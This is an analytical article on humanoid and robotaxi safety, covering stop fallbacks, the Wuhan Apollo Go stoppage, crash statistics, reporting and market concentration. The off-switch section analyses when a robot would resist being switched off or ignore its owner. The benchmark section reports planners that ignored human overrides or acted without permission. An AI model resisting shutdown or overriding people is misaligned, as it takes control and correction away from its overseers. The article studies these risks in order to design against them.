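On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it says can work near people without barriers. An Agility executive told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't use 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). When the robot's sensors and AI software detect a person, it can walk around her, stop or sit down. *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (techAU) reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses if she comes too close. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space at a safe distance without physical contact.

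Sitting is a good fallback because a seated robot has less far to fall. But sitting down takes time, and Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, so people need to be out of its reach in case it falls before it is seated. If it needs two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres in that time. To keep the person at least its own height away, the robot would have to react when they are still five metres away, so in a busy aisle it might spend much of the day sitting down.

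Stopping the robot in the new design also depends on an AI system, because software has to recognise the person first. Agility plans to sell Digit 5 in the EU, where an outside body may have to assess that system, depending on how "self-evolving" is interpreted. Customers can't get early access until the first half of 2027, so the evidence so far comes from the company itself. Bloomberg cautions that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

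ISO says its planned standard for balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, is under committee review. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This is sensible while nobody knows whether sitting, kneeling or a soft shell works best. But an inspector can enforce an outcome only with an agreed test, and Prather and colleagues found no standard test for balance as a safety function. Until one exists, a buyer could write its own test into the contract. For instance, the robot could be required to reach a pose that needs no power within three seconds of any stop, without touching a dummy two metres away.

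### The Wuhan stoppage

Even a machine that can't fall over can create danger by stopping. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began to halt on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. Police said the halts began at 20:57, and cars stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so roughly one in ten stopped.

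The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) retells one passenger's account from a Chinese newspaper. His car jerked as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen told him to keep his seat belt on and said staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so he pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let him get out.

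The emergency call failed in some cars, according to the South Korean newspaper etnews (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that passengers said the app still showed their trips as normal. The police recorded no injuries, though several outlets mention rear-end collisions.

The cause remains unconfirmed. The police spoke of a system failure. ifeng.com's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. The article names no source for this explanation. It fits what the agent told the passenger, and experts quoted by Internet Info Agency also suspected a lost connection, but it doesn't explain why only about a tenth of the fleet stopped. By 5 September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes, according to FintecDaily, although some cars were already carrying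 passengers again in outer districts. Regulators had already frozen new robotaxi permits, as The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported in April.

Since 18 August, Baidu's terms of use have listed network failures, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. Even if a court enforces that clause against passengers, it can't bind a driver who runs into a stationary robotaxi, because that driver didn't order the ride.

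### How San Francisco differed

Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls the Waymo stoppage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 similar but less dramatic. The streets looked similar on both nights, but the failures were different. The San Francisco stoppage began outside the company, with a power cut that affected 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Most cars could still drive, but some stood waiting for overloaded remote staff to respond.

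That allowed Waymo to suspend its service, order its cars to pull over and park, and bring them back to their depots in waves. Baidu may not have been able to do the same, because nobody could have sent the Wuhan cars such an order if they had lost contact with the cloud. Waymo's method also had limits, because the power cut disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze after an earthquake, flood or fire, when the streets have to be clear and networks are most likely to fail.

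Waymo published its explanation within days and said its own rule was partly to blame. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to send the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Other operators can learn from this explanation, but Baidu has not yet said what failed in Wuhan, so they can't learn much from that incident.

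### When stopping in place is the wrong response

There is a good case for stopping on the spot, because the rule is simple and easy to test, and a car with faulty software shouldn't keep driving. One taxi stopping on a quiet street puts hardly anyone in danger. The rule is much worse when a hundred cars stop within minutes on fast roads, because they block each other, other traffic and the people sent to move them.

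The fallback should therefore depend on what still works. A car that has lost only its connection can still detect the road and leave the traffic lane by itself. One that has lost its cameras may have no better choice than to brake where it is. The same reasoning applies to robots that walk or carry things.

| Robot and place | Danger if it stops dead | Better fallback while it can still move |
|---|---|---|
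| Robotaxi on an elevated road | Rear-end collisions, stranded passengers | Drive slowly to the next exit or lay-by |
| Delivery robot on a crossing | The lights change and traffic moves off | Finish crossing, then park beside a wall |
| Humanoid with a full kettle | It spills boiling water or falls with it | Put the kettle down, then sit |
| Humanoid helping someone out of bed | The person hangs half lifted | Lower the person, let go, then step back |

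China's draft mandatory standard on the safety of automated driving systems requires the system to respond reasonably with its onboard resources when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to ifeng.com, and forbids it to leave the problem to remote staff. The industry ministry published a version for comment in February 2026, before the Wuhan stoppage, and the drafters finished the text for final approval on 16 June.

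Baidu could argue that braking with the hazard lights on also counts as a reasonable response. A regulator could rule out that argument by testing the worst case. It would drive a car in the fast lane of an elevated road, cut the car's connection, and fail the car if it stopped in a traffic lane that it could have left.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, by contrast, bans operating without an active supervisory function. A manufacturer that reads the ban literally could build warehouse robots that stop as soon as the wireless network fails, even in front of a fire exit. The European Commission could reduce this risk by stating in its guidance that the short trip to a parking spot counts as part of the stop.

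A drawback of coping locally is that the robot makes more decisions without a person when conditions are unusual, so any approval has to cover how it behaves alone. A robot that needs remote help to get out of the way safely isn't ready for places where it could block somebody.

### Whether a robot would let itself be switched off

All these measures assume that the robot doesn't resist. A robot that plans well might resist without malice, for example by walking away from a person reaching for the button, because it can't finish its task once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason to accept being switched off.

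Their machine wants whatever is good for a particular human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to let it continue or switch it off. If U is the value of the plan to the human, negative if it does harm, and E stands for the average over everything the machine considers possible, then

Gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

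The first term is the machine's expected utility if the human stops every harmful plan and allows every good one. The second is the highest expected utility it can get without asking the human. The first is never smaller than the second, so a machine overseen by a reliable human loses nothing by leaving its off switch alone.

Suppose a home robot is about to throw away a pile of old magazines. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them away is worth 10 points to her, and a 40% chance that she collects them, in which case she loses 10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. If it waits for her decision and she never errs, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. The table also shows the result for an owner who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

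| How sure the robot is | Owner's errors | Act at once | Wait for the owner | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 95% | None | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 100% | None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 | −1 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing from the switch, and if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by ignoring her. With these numbers, the robot does better by waiting only if the owner is wrong less often than it expects to be itself. Asking also doesn't help if the owner trusts the robot so much that she approves everything, since the robot gets the same 2 points as if it hadn't asked.

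The robot's confidence may also be misplaced. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that a machine of this kind can ignore a shutdown command if its designers gave it mistaken assumptions about what people want. A robot that is completely sure but wrong would keep going when people most need to switch it off.

The game is a useful goal for designers, who should build planners that stay unsure about what people want and treat an attempt to switch them off as information about it. It doesn't describe a model like Redwood, which makes no such calculation. Any robot's stop should run through a separate controller that can override the model, so that nobody's safety depends on whether the model has a reason to cooperate.

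### Who may stop a robot

A robot should be easy to stop and hard to restart, because a careless restart can injure somebody, whereas a needless stop loses only a little work if the robot's fallback state is safe.

Anyone near a robot should be able to stop that robot alone, without an app or a password. A button on the body isn't enough. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows one on the rear of the RBQ, a four-legged robot, and says the robot may travel up to about a metre on flat ground before it stops. Someone reaching for such a button on a humanoid would be standing where the robot may fall. A spoken "stop" works from a distance, and also works offline if the robot recognises the word on board. Pranksters will stop delivery robots for fun, and operators who use public pavements will have to accept some of that.

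The owner of a home robot needs to be able to keep it off until somebody in the home turns it on again. No update or remote command should override that choice. The owner must also be able to end a session in which an Expert or another remote person is steering the robot.

The operator should be able to stop any or all of the robots in its fleet, because nobody else can see that twenty robots in different places have the same fault. It also has to decide how quickly to stop them. A fault that makes robots hit people justifies stopping them all immediately, but if the fault is in the billing software, they can finish moving what they are carrying first.

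Police officers and firefighters at the scene need the bystander's stop plus a way to move the robot afterwards, since a stopped Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and could block a doorway. A regulator should have the legal power to order an operator to halt a fleet or clear a district of robots within a set time. A direct switch would be faster, but it would let one official, or anyone who broke into the regulator's office, halt every robot in the country. An order takes a few minutes longer and leaves a record of who asked for what.

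### Protecting the remote stop

Attackers could also target any remote stop. Prather and colleagues list malicious control among the risks of networked humanoids, and someone who gained access to a fleet's stop command could deliberately cause another incident like the one in Wuhan. An attacker could also block the signal, so that a dangerous robot keeps going after its supervisor tells it to stop.

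A good fallback state is the first protection against a false stop. If an attacker triggers one in self-driving cars, the cars park on a street instead of blocking an expressway. Each robot should check that a command comes from the operator and isn't a recording of an old one. The stop channel should carry only stop commands, so that an attacker who breaks into it can't steer the robots.

Operators can also limit how quickly one person can stop robots. If a single login can stop at most 50 robots a minute, an intruder who is locked out after two minutes can have stopped no more than 100 robots in a fleet of 1,000. Under the same limit, stopping the whole fleet in an emergency would take 20 minutes, so a second authorised person must be able to lift the limit immediately. Stopping a single robot should never require a second person's approval.

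The operator can send the robot regular messages, and the robot can go to its fallback state by itself if they stop, so an attacker who jams the network can't keep it running. The attacker could still use jamming to force robots into the fallback state. The button on the robot and the handheld control on site should work without the internet.

### A checklist for a stop drill

An operator should run this drill before first use, and again after any update that affects movement, balance or communication. The fall tests need a barrier and a dummy.

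1. Press the stop while the robot moves at full speed with its heaviest permitted load. Measure the distance and time to standstill, and check that it drops nothing.
2. Cut the power completely in mid-step. Record where the robot falls and how hard it hits the dummy, and keep people at least that far away in normal use.
3. Disconnect the robot in the worst place where it may work, such as a crossing, a staircase or a fire exit. It must reach its fallback state without help.
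4. Disconnect a tenth of the fleet at once, then all of it. Count the robots that block a lane, a door or each other.
5. Ask someone who has never seen the robot to stop it, and time the attempt. Repeat with a spoken command in a noisy room and no connection.
6. Call the emergency line from beside a stranded robot. Note how long it takes to reach a person, and whether the screen and the app show that the robot has stopped.
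7. Have the security team send a copy of an old stop command, which the robot must reject. Then block a real one and check that the robot parks itself.
8. Let an unauthorised person try to restart the robot. It must stay off until somebody has checked the area around it.
9. Ask the local fire service to move a stopped robot out of a doorway with the equipment it normally carries.
10. Compare the log with what observers wrote down. It should show who stopped each robot, when, on which software version, and who allowed it to start again.

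## Judging whether a robot is safe enough, before and after release

Before release, a manufacturer can prove that particular functions work. For example, a drill lasting a day or two can show whether people can stop the robot. But these tests reveal almost nothing about how often the robot will seriously injure someone, because such injuries should be too rare to occur during testing. Proving that the injury rate is low requires counting both injuries and hours of use after release.

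### The rule of three

Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it works for *n* hours without causing one is

Chance of a clean record = e^(−rn)

where e is about 2.718. A clean record is unlikely if the rate is high, so an inspector who sees one can rule out the high rates. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is 2.996, or almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, then,

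Highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours of operation without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million hours. The size of the fleet determines how long that takes.

| Robots, each working 10 hours a day | Time to collect 30 million hours |
|---|---|
| 20 | 411 years |
| 500 | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 10 months |
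| 100,000 | 1 month |

A robot ten times safer than required can still fail this test. If its true rate is one injury per 100 million hours, the fleet has a 26% chance of injuring somebody within 30 million hours. After one injury, the fleet needs about 47 million hours in total to support the same claim, and after two it needs about 63 million.

The rule also works only if the robot stays the same. An update that changes how it moves restarts the count, at least for injuries the update could affect. With monthly updates, 500 robots collect only 150,000 hours on each version, enough to show a rate below one injury per 50,000 hours.

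Small pilots are therefore weak evidence about rare injuries. If 20 humanoids work in homes ten hours a day for a year and hurt nobody, those 73,000 hours still can't rule out a rate of one serious injury per 24,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 of the same robots working the same hours would seriously injure about 41 people a day.

### What approval before sale can rest on

The regulator wants proof of safety before it allows a large fleet, but the manufacturer cannot produce that proof without one. One way to resolve this is to break the risk into parts that a laboratory can test.

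A home robot's arm might hit a child. The injury rate is how often a child comes within reach, multiplied by the probability that the robot fails to avoid the child and the probability that a contact causes a serious injury. If a child comes within reach once every 100 hours and every contact causes a serious injury, the robot can fail only once in 100,000 encounters and still meet the target of one injury per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 trials with a dummy without a failure. If a separate controller limits the arm's speed and force so that only one contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury, the robot can fail once in 100 encounters and still meet the target, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to show it.

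The result is only as accurate as its inputs. Somebody has to measure how often children come within reach in real homes, and impact tests have to support the figure of one in 1,000. The result also holds only if the two protections fail independently. If the speed limiter uses the same camera as the AI model, a smear on the lens can disable both. The calculation covers only one hazard, so the manufacturer needs separate ones for hot liquids and stairs, and can't do one for a hazard that nobody thought of.

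Under EU rules, the manufacturer will usually carry out the conformity assessment itself, so it is more important that a regulator can see these numbers and challenge them. Developers of self-driving cars present such reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to release. Waymo uses its crash statistics as a later check on its safety case, and doesn't claim that a fall in crashes alone makes a car "safe enough".

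### Simulation, scenario tests and near misses

Simulation can produce millions of hours of testing overnight, including situations too dangerous to stage. But a million simulated hours without an accident are evidence about how the robot behaves around simulated children, who do only what a programmer imagined. Simulators also have trouble reproducing the physics of contact, which is how robots injure people. A regulator can check a simulator by making the manufacturer predict the results of physical tests before running them. If the simulator predicts two failures in 1,000 grasps of a full cup and the real robot has nine, the regulator has little reason to trust the simulator's figures for rarer failures.

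Scenario tests put the real robot in a staged situation, such as a dummy child stepping out from behind a sofa. They are repeatable and well suited to setting a legal pass mark. But a manufacturer can train its model on the published scenarios, so the test body should keep some scenarios secret and vary the furniture, lighting and clothes in the rest.

Near misses happen often enough to count within weeks, and they are most useful for comparing two versions of the same robot. Converting them into an injury rate is much riskier, because the ratio of minor events to serious ones differs between machines and people. In the crash study described below, 37% of human drivers' police-reported crashes injured somebody, against 22% of comparable Waymo crashes. Applying the human ratio to Waymo would have overestimated its injuries by about two thirds. The same method could underestimate injuries from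 a strong robot that moves gently most of the time. A robot also won't log a near miss with a child it didn't detect, so an update that worsens its detection could make it appear safer.

### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis have the best public safety data of any advanced robot, mainly because Waymo publishes its mileage. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

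Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo calculated the human crash rates from police reports and official mileage figures for the same areas. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They raised the human injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.

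Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about three, compared with 58 expected for human drivers). These newer numbers haven't been peer reviewed, although the method has.

The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only those for which they thought a reasonable person would have called the police, instead of adjusting the human figures upwards. This left 22% of the crashes, including the doubtful cases. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or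 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The paper has not yet passed peer review, and the judgement about calling the police is subjective.

The human baseline is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's method and 1.49 by the institute's. Most of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes and the extra weight on dense districts. Waymo's rate is less than half the human one even if a sceptic compares the lower baseline with every injury alleged against Waymo, 0.67 per million miles. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because it counts minor injuries only for Waymo.

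Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers, which is why the institute's researchers had to judge 736 descriptions one by one. The precision of the comparison depends on the smaller group, and Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to put the overall reduction between 60% and 75%, even though human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same period. But 64 crashes are too few to support conclusions about individual cities or types of crash. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human one, based on only two crashes, and three collisions with cyclists can't show whether Waymo does better or worse than people.

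Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) raises a more serious objection in its title, that human drivers set too low a standard. The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a robot can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Comparing robots with sober, attentive drivers is hard because nobody knows how many miles those people drive. Insurance claims allow a comparison with drivers of the latest car models, a slightly tougher standard than the human average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for those drivers.

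Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to hurt. About half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers all companies, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure somebody. An empty car can hurt a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

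Deaths are harder to judge. The institute found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could still have been almost three times the human rate. Waymo would need to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below the human average.

Together, the studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. They don't support the same claim for other robotaxi companies, whose mileage isn't public, and they provide no evidence about humanoid robots.

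### What robot benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare systems. Most robot benchmarks score whether the robot finishes the job. Some newer ones test safety, usually by giving the AI model that plans the robot's actions a dangerous instruction or an ordinary task with a hidden hazard. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot stays under control while it works. In one example, a kitchen robot can't find a mug and needs permission to open a certain cabinet. If it opens the cabinet without permission and finds the mug, it gets full marks on a benchmark that scores only task completion but loses points on this one.

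Researchers tested four simplified systems in 125 scenarios set in simulated homes. The first was a planner designed only to finish the task. The second imitated SayCan, a Google design in which a language model proposes actions and a second model estimates whether the robot can perform them. The third wrote its own code as it went along. The fourth was the first planner with added checks on permissions, software versions and human orders.

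| System | Tasks completed | Human overrides obeyed | Software changes noticed | Overall control score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only planner | 90% | 0% | 40% | 0.58 |
| SayCan-style planner | 90% | 0% | 68% | 0.72 |
| Code-writing planner | 88% | 40% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Planner with added checks | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |

The checks reduced the number of tasks completed. The planner that obeyed every override completed a fifth fewer, partly because a robot that stops when told to doesn't finish the job. Noticing a software change was also much easier than adapting to it. The best system noticed every change but scored only 0.32 for adapting its plan to the new permissions.

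The overall score is a poor guide for a regulator, because the SayCan-style planner ignored every human order and still scored 0.72. A regulator should set a separate pass mark for each ability, and a robot that ignores an order to stop should fail no matter how well it does on everything else.

The results should be treated with caution because the winning system contained the same checks that the benchmark rewards, and that system's designers also wrote the rules that defined a correct answer. All four systems scored almost perfectly on recovering from faults, so that part of the test doesn't separate good systems from bad ones. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the code-writing planner's success at detecting worsening conditions, 40% in one place and 88% in another. The benchmark doesn't measure how hard a robot hits somebody, so a high score can't replace an impact test. Its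 scenarios are most useful as a list of questions to ask about a real robot.

### Recording, reporting and investigating accidents

After release, a regulator depends on records that the company doesn't want to make or can't easily interpret in its own favour. The first comes from an event recorder in the robot. It should keep at least the 30 seconds before an accident, including sensor data, joint forces, the model's commands, the software version, and whether the robot or a remote operator was in control. The trigger has to be a physical event, such as a fall, a hard contact or a press of the stop button, because a model that failed to detect a person won't detect the accident either. In a home, the robot can encrypt the recording and overwrite it if nothing happens.

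The most developed reporting system for advanced robots is the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first they had to report any physical contact. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, set minimum thresholds for property damage, similar to those for human drivers. Companies now file fewer reports of trivial damage, but the reports also leave out some minor events that might be early signs of a worse crash.

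Teoh and colleagues found the data hard to use. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies had filed duplicates and updates. Nearly every description had passages blacked out. The form doesn't show who or what was driving at the moment of impact, and it doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote advice. Companies also don't have to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues concluded that people can't keep reading every description by hand as fleets grow.

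Companies write the crash descriptions themselves and leave things out. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions, then compared the results with the boxes that companies tick on the same form. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and made the crash sound too minor to report. The same was true of 18% of crashes in which an airbag had gone off. This doesn't prove that anybody hid anything, but regulators should rely on fixed fields and raw recordings before written descriptions.

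The order covers vehicles on public roads, so a humanoid that breaks somebody's arm in a warehouse falls under other rules. An American employer must tell OSHA within 24 hours if a worker is admitted to hospital, and within eight hours of learning of a death. Those rules don't require the employer to report the robot's software version or its operating hours, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without the hours.

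Someone other than the company and the regulator should find the cause of serious accidents, since the regulator may have approved the robot. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this for transport. It can't fine anyone, which makes it easier for engineers to talk to it. In 2026 it opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, although the child's injuries were minor. A legislature could empower a similar body to investigate robots in homes and workplaces, and require it to publish its findings. If such a body had published a report on the Wuhan stoppage, other operators would not have had to wait for Baidu to explain it.

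### How reporting fails

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over, a fallback manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, and injured her further by dragging her about six metres underneath it.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. The company's managers played a video of the accident in meetings with officials. But according to the law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, they had connection problems and didn't point out the dragging, choosing to rely on the video to show it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It later admitted in a criminal case that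 it had filed a false report, and was fined $500,000. Both sums were small for a company of that size, and losing its permits cost it far more.

The case shows why a regulator needs to receive the recording itself, automatically and soon after a crash. Otherwise, officials will learn that a car moved again after the crash only if they already suspect it and ask.

Some dangers never become incidents that a company has to report. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that tests showed its humanoid could hit hard enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors, and dismissed him days after he made his most detailed complaints. Figure says his allegations are false and that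 it dismissed him for poor performance.

These are claims in a lawsuit, and Gruendel may be wrong about some or all of them. But the dispute concerns measurements that an outside laboratory could repeat in an afternoon. If every manufacturer had to file its impact test results, including the bad ones, the regulator would depend less on employees willing to risk their jobs. Employees who report dangers still need legal protection, because they know which tests the company decided not to run.

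### Recalls and software updates

In the United States, a recall means that a manufacturer notifies the regulator of a safety defect and fixes it for free. For robots, the fix is often an update over the network. Waymo's June 2026 recall over road closure signs, for example, addressed one mistake in the software that every car shared. An operator with its own fleet can correct every vehicle within days, whereas owners of ordinary cars often ignore recall letters for years.

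A software update can also spread a new mistake just as fast. To limit the harm, the manufacturer usually updates a few robots first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it has 10,000 robots, each working 10 hours a day, and an update introduces a fault that causes one serious injury per 100,000 hours.

| Stage, one week each | Robots with the update | Hours | Chance that an injury reveals the fault |
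|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 7,000 | 7% |
| Second | 1,000 | 70,000 | 50% |
| Third | 10,000 | 700,000 | 99.9% |

A company that updates every robot at once should expect seven serious injuries in the first week. In a gradual rollout, the first two stages together have a slightly better than even chance of revealing the fault after one or two injuries. However, a first week without incident among 100 robots is almost no evidence against a rare fault. Gradual rollout is much better at catching frequent faults, such as a bug that makes every robot drop what it is holding. The company can also look for faults by comparing near misses among the updated robots with those among the others during the same week. The first group should include difficult homes and sites as well as the company's own offices.

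When an update fixes a safety fault, gradual rollout leaves most of the fleet with that fault for two more weeks. In the meantime, the operator can restrict what the robots do, for example by keeping taxis away from streets with roadworks or stopping robots from carrying hot liquids. Each robot should also keep the previous software version so that the operator can restore it within minutes, unless that version has a known security hole.

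### What a regulator should receive every month

Accident counts mean little without knowing how much the robots were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 1.67 reported self-driving incidents per million miles in California, but limits in the available data meant that it divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. For robots that mostly stay in one building, hours of use are a better measure than miles.

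Each operator of a commercial fleet and each manufacturer of home robots should file at least the following every month. They should report serious injuries and deaths separately within 24 hours, with the recording attached.

| Monthly data | Detail needed | What the regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation, and miles for vehicles | By place, task, software version, and whether the robot worked alone, with advice or under teleoperation | Calculate every other rate |
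| Injuries | Severity on a standard medical or police scale, including people outside the robot or vehicle | Compare robots with each other and with people |
| Falls, hard contacts and dropped loads | Counted above a fixed force or weight, whether or not anyone was hurt | Spot a worsening fleet before an injury |
| Emergency stops | Who or what triggered each one, and whether the robot reached its fallback state | Find stops that fail or block people |
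| Requests for human help | Number per 1,000 hours, and the longest waits | Check the supervision ratio, using rates that robotaxi companies have refused to disclose |
| Software updates | Date, purpose, number of robots at each stage, and any reversal | Link a change in injuries to a change in software |
| Open recalls | Robots not yet fixed, and the restrictions on them | Order the rest out of service |
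| Corrections | Every change to an earlier report, with the reason | Notice a company whose first reports are regularly incomplete |

A robot's software can produce nearly all of this automatically, so the burden on a small operator should be modest. The regulator should publish each company's hours and injuries. Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them, since Waymo already publishes its miles and crashes.

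## Avoiding dependence on one supplier or operator

A regulator could also use the hours that companies report every month to see how much of a town's or a hospital's work depends on one company. Even when a robot is safe, insured and well supervised, its users can lose the help they depend on if the company behind it goes bankrupt or a government stops a shipment.

A hospital whose robots carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards may depend on the operator that runs them, the AI model that guides them, the cloud or network that connects them, and the country that makes the robots and their parts. Removing one dependence often leaves the others in place. If the hospital hires a second operator that leases the same robots from the same factory, it is protected if one operator goes bankrupt, but not against a bad software update.

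| Dependence on | What can go wrong | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | Bankruptcy, a strike or a lost permit | Its share of robot hours in each place and service, and the days needed to replace it | A second operator, step-in rights |
| One AI model | A bad update or security hole reaches every robot that uses it | Share of robot hours on each model, counting versions of a common base model together | A different model in part of the fleet |
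| One cloud or network | An outage stops robots of several brands | Hours of useful work a robot can do after disconnection | Onboard software, a second cloud |
| One country | An export ban, sanctions or a war | Share of robots and key parts from each country, and the months needed to replace the scarcest part | Spare parts in stock, a supplier elsewhere |

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, an American market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that adds more than 100 points to such a market is suspect. The Trump administration has kept these 2023 guidelines, according to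 The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026).

Inc. Russia lists the five largest humanoid makers of 2025 as AgiBot with 30.4%, Unitree with 26.4%, UBTech with 5.2%, Leju with 4.9% and Tesla with 4.7%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,694, so the index was at least that high. No other firm was bigger than Tesla, so the rest of the market could have added at most about 133 points, the equivalent of six more firms with 4.7% each. That would bring the total to roughly 1,827. These figures are not precise enough to show which side of the threshold the market was on.

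The choice of data affects the concentration index more than the missing firms do. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the two leaders shares of nearly 32% and 27%, and the top five alone contribute about 1,800 points. The research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000 robots in 2025 and gave AgiBot 39% and Unitree 32% (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), which produces an index of about 2,630. By the first half of 2026, Counterpoint's figures also put the market well above the threshold. Its *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives AgiBot more than 43% and Unitree 31%, so the five largest makers contribute about 2,860 points.

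The threshold applies only to mergers, so a company that grows by selling more robots never triggers it, however large it gets. If Unitree bought Leju, with 2.9% of the market in 2026, the index would rise by 2 × 31 × 2.9, or 180 points, and an American authority would have grounds to object. If UBTech bought Leju, the index would rise by only 26 points.

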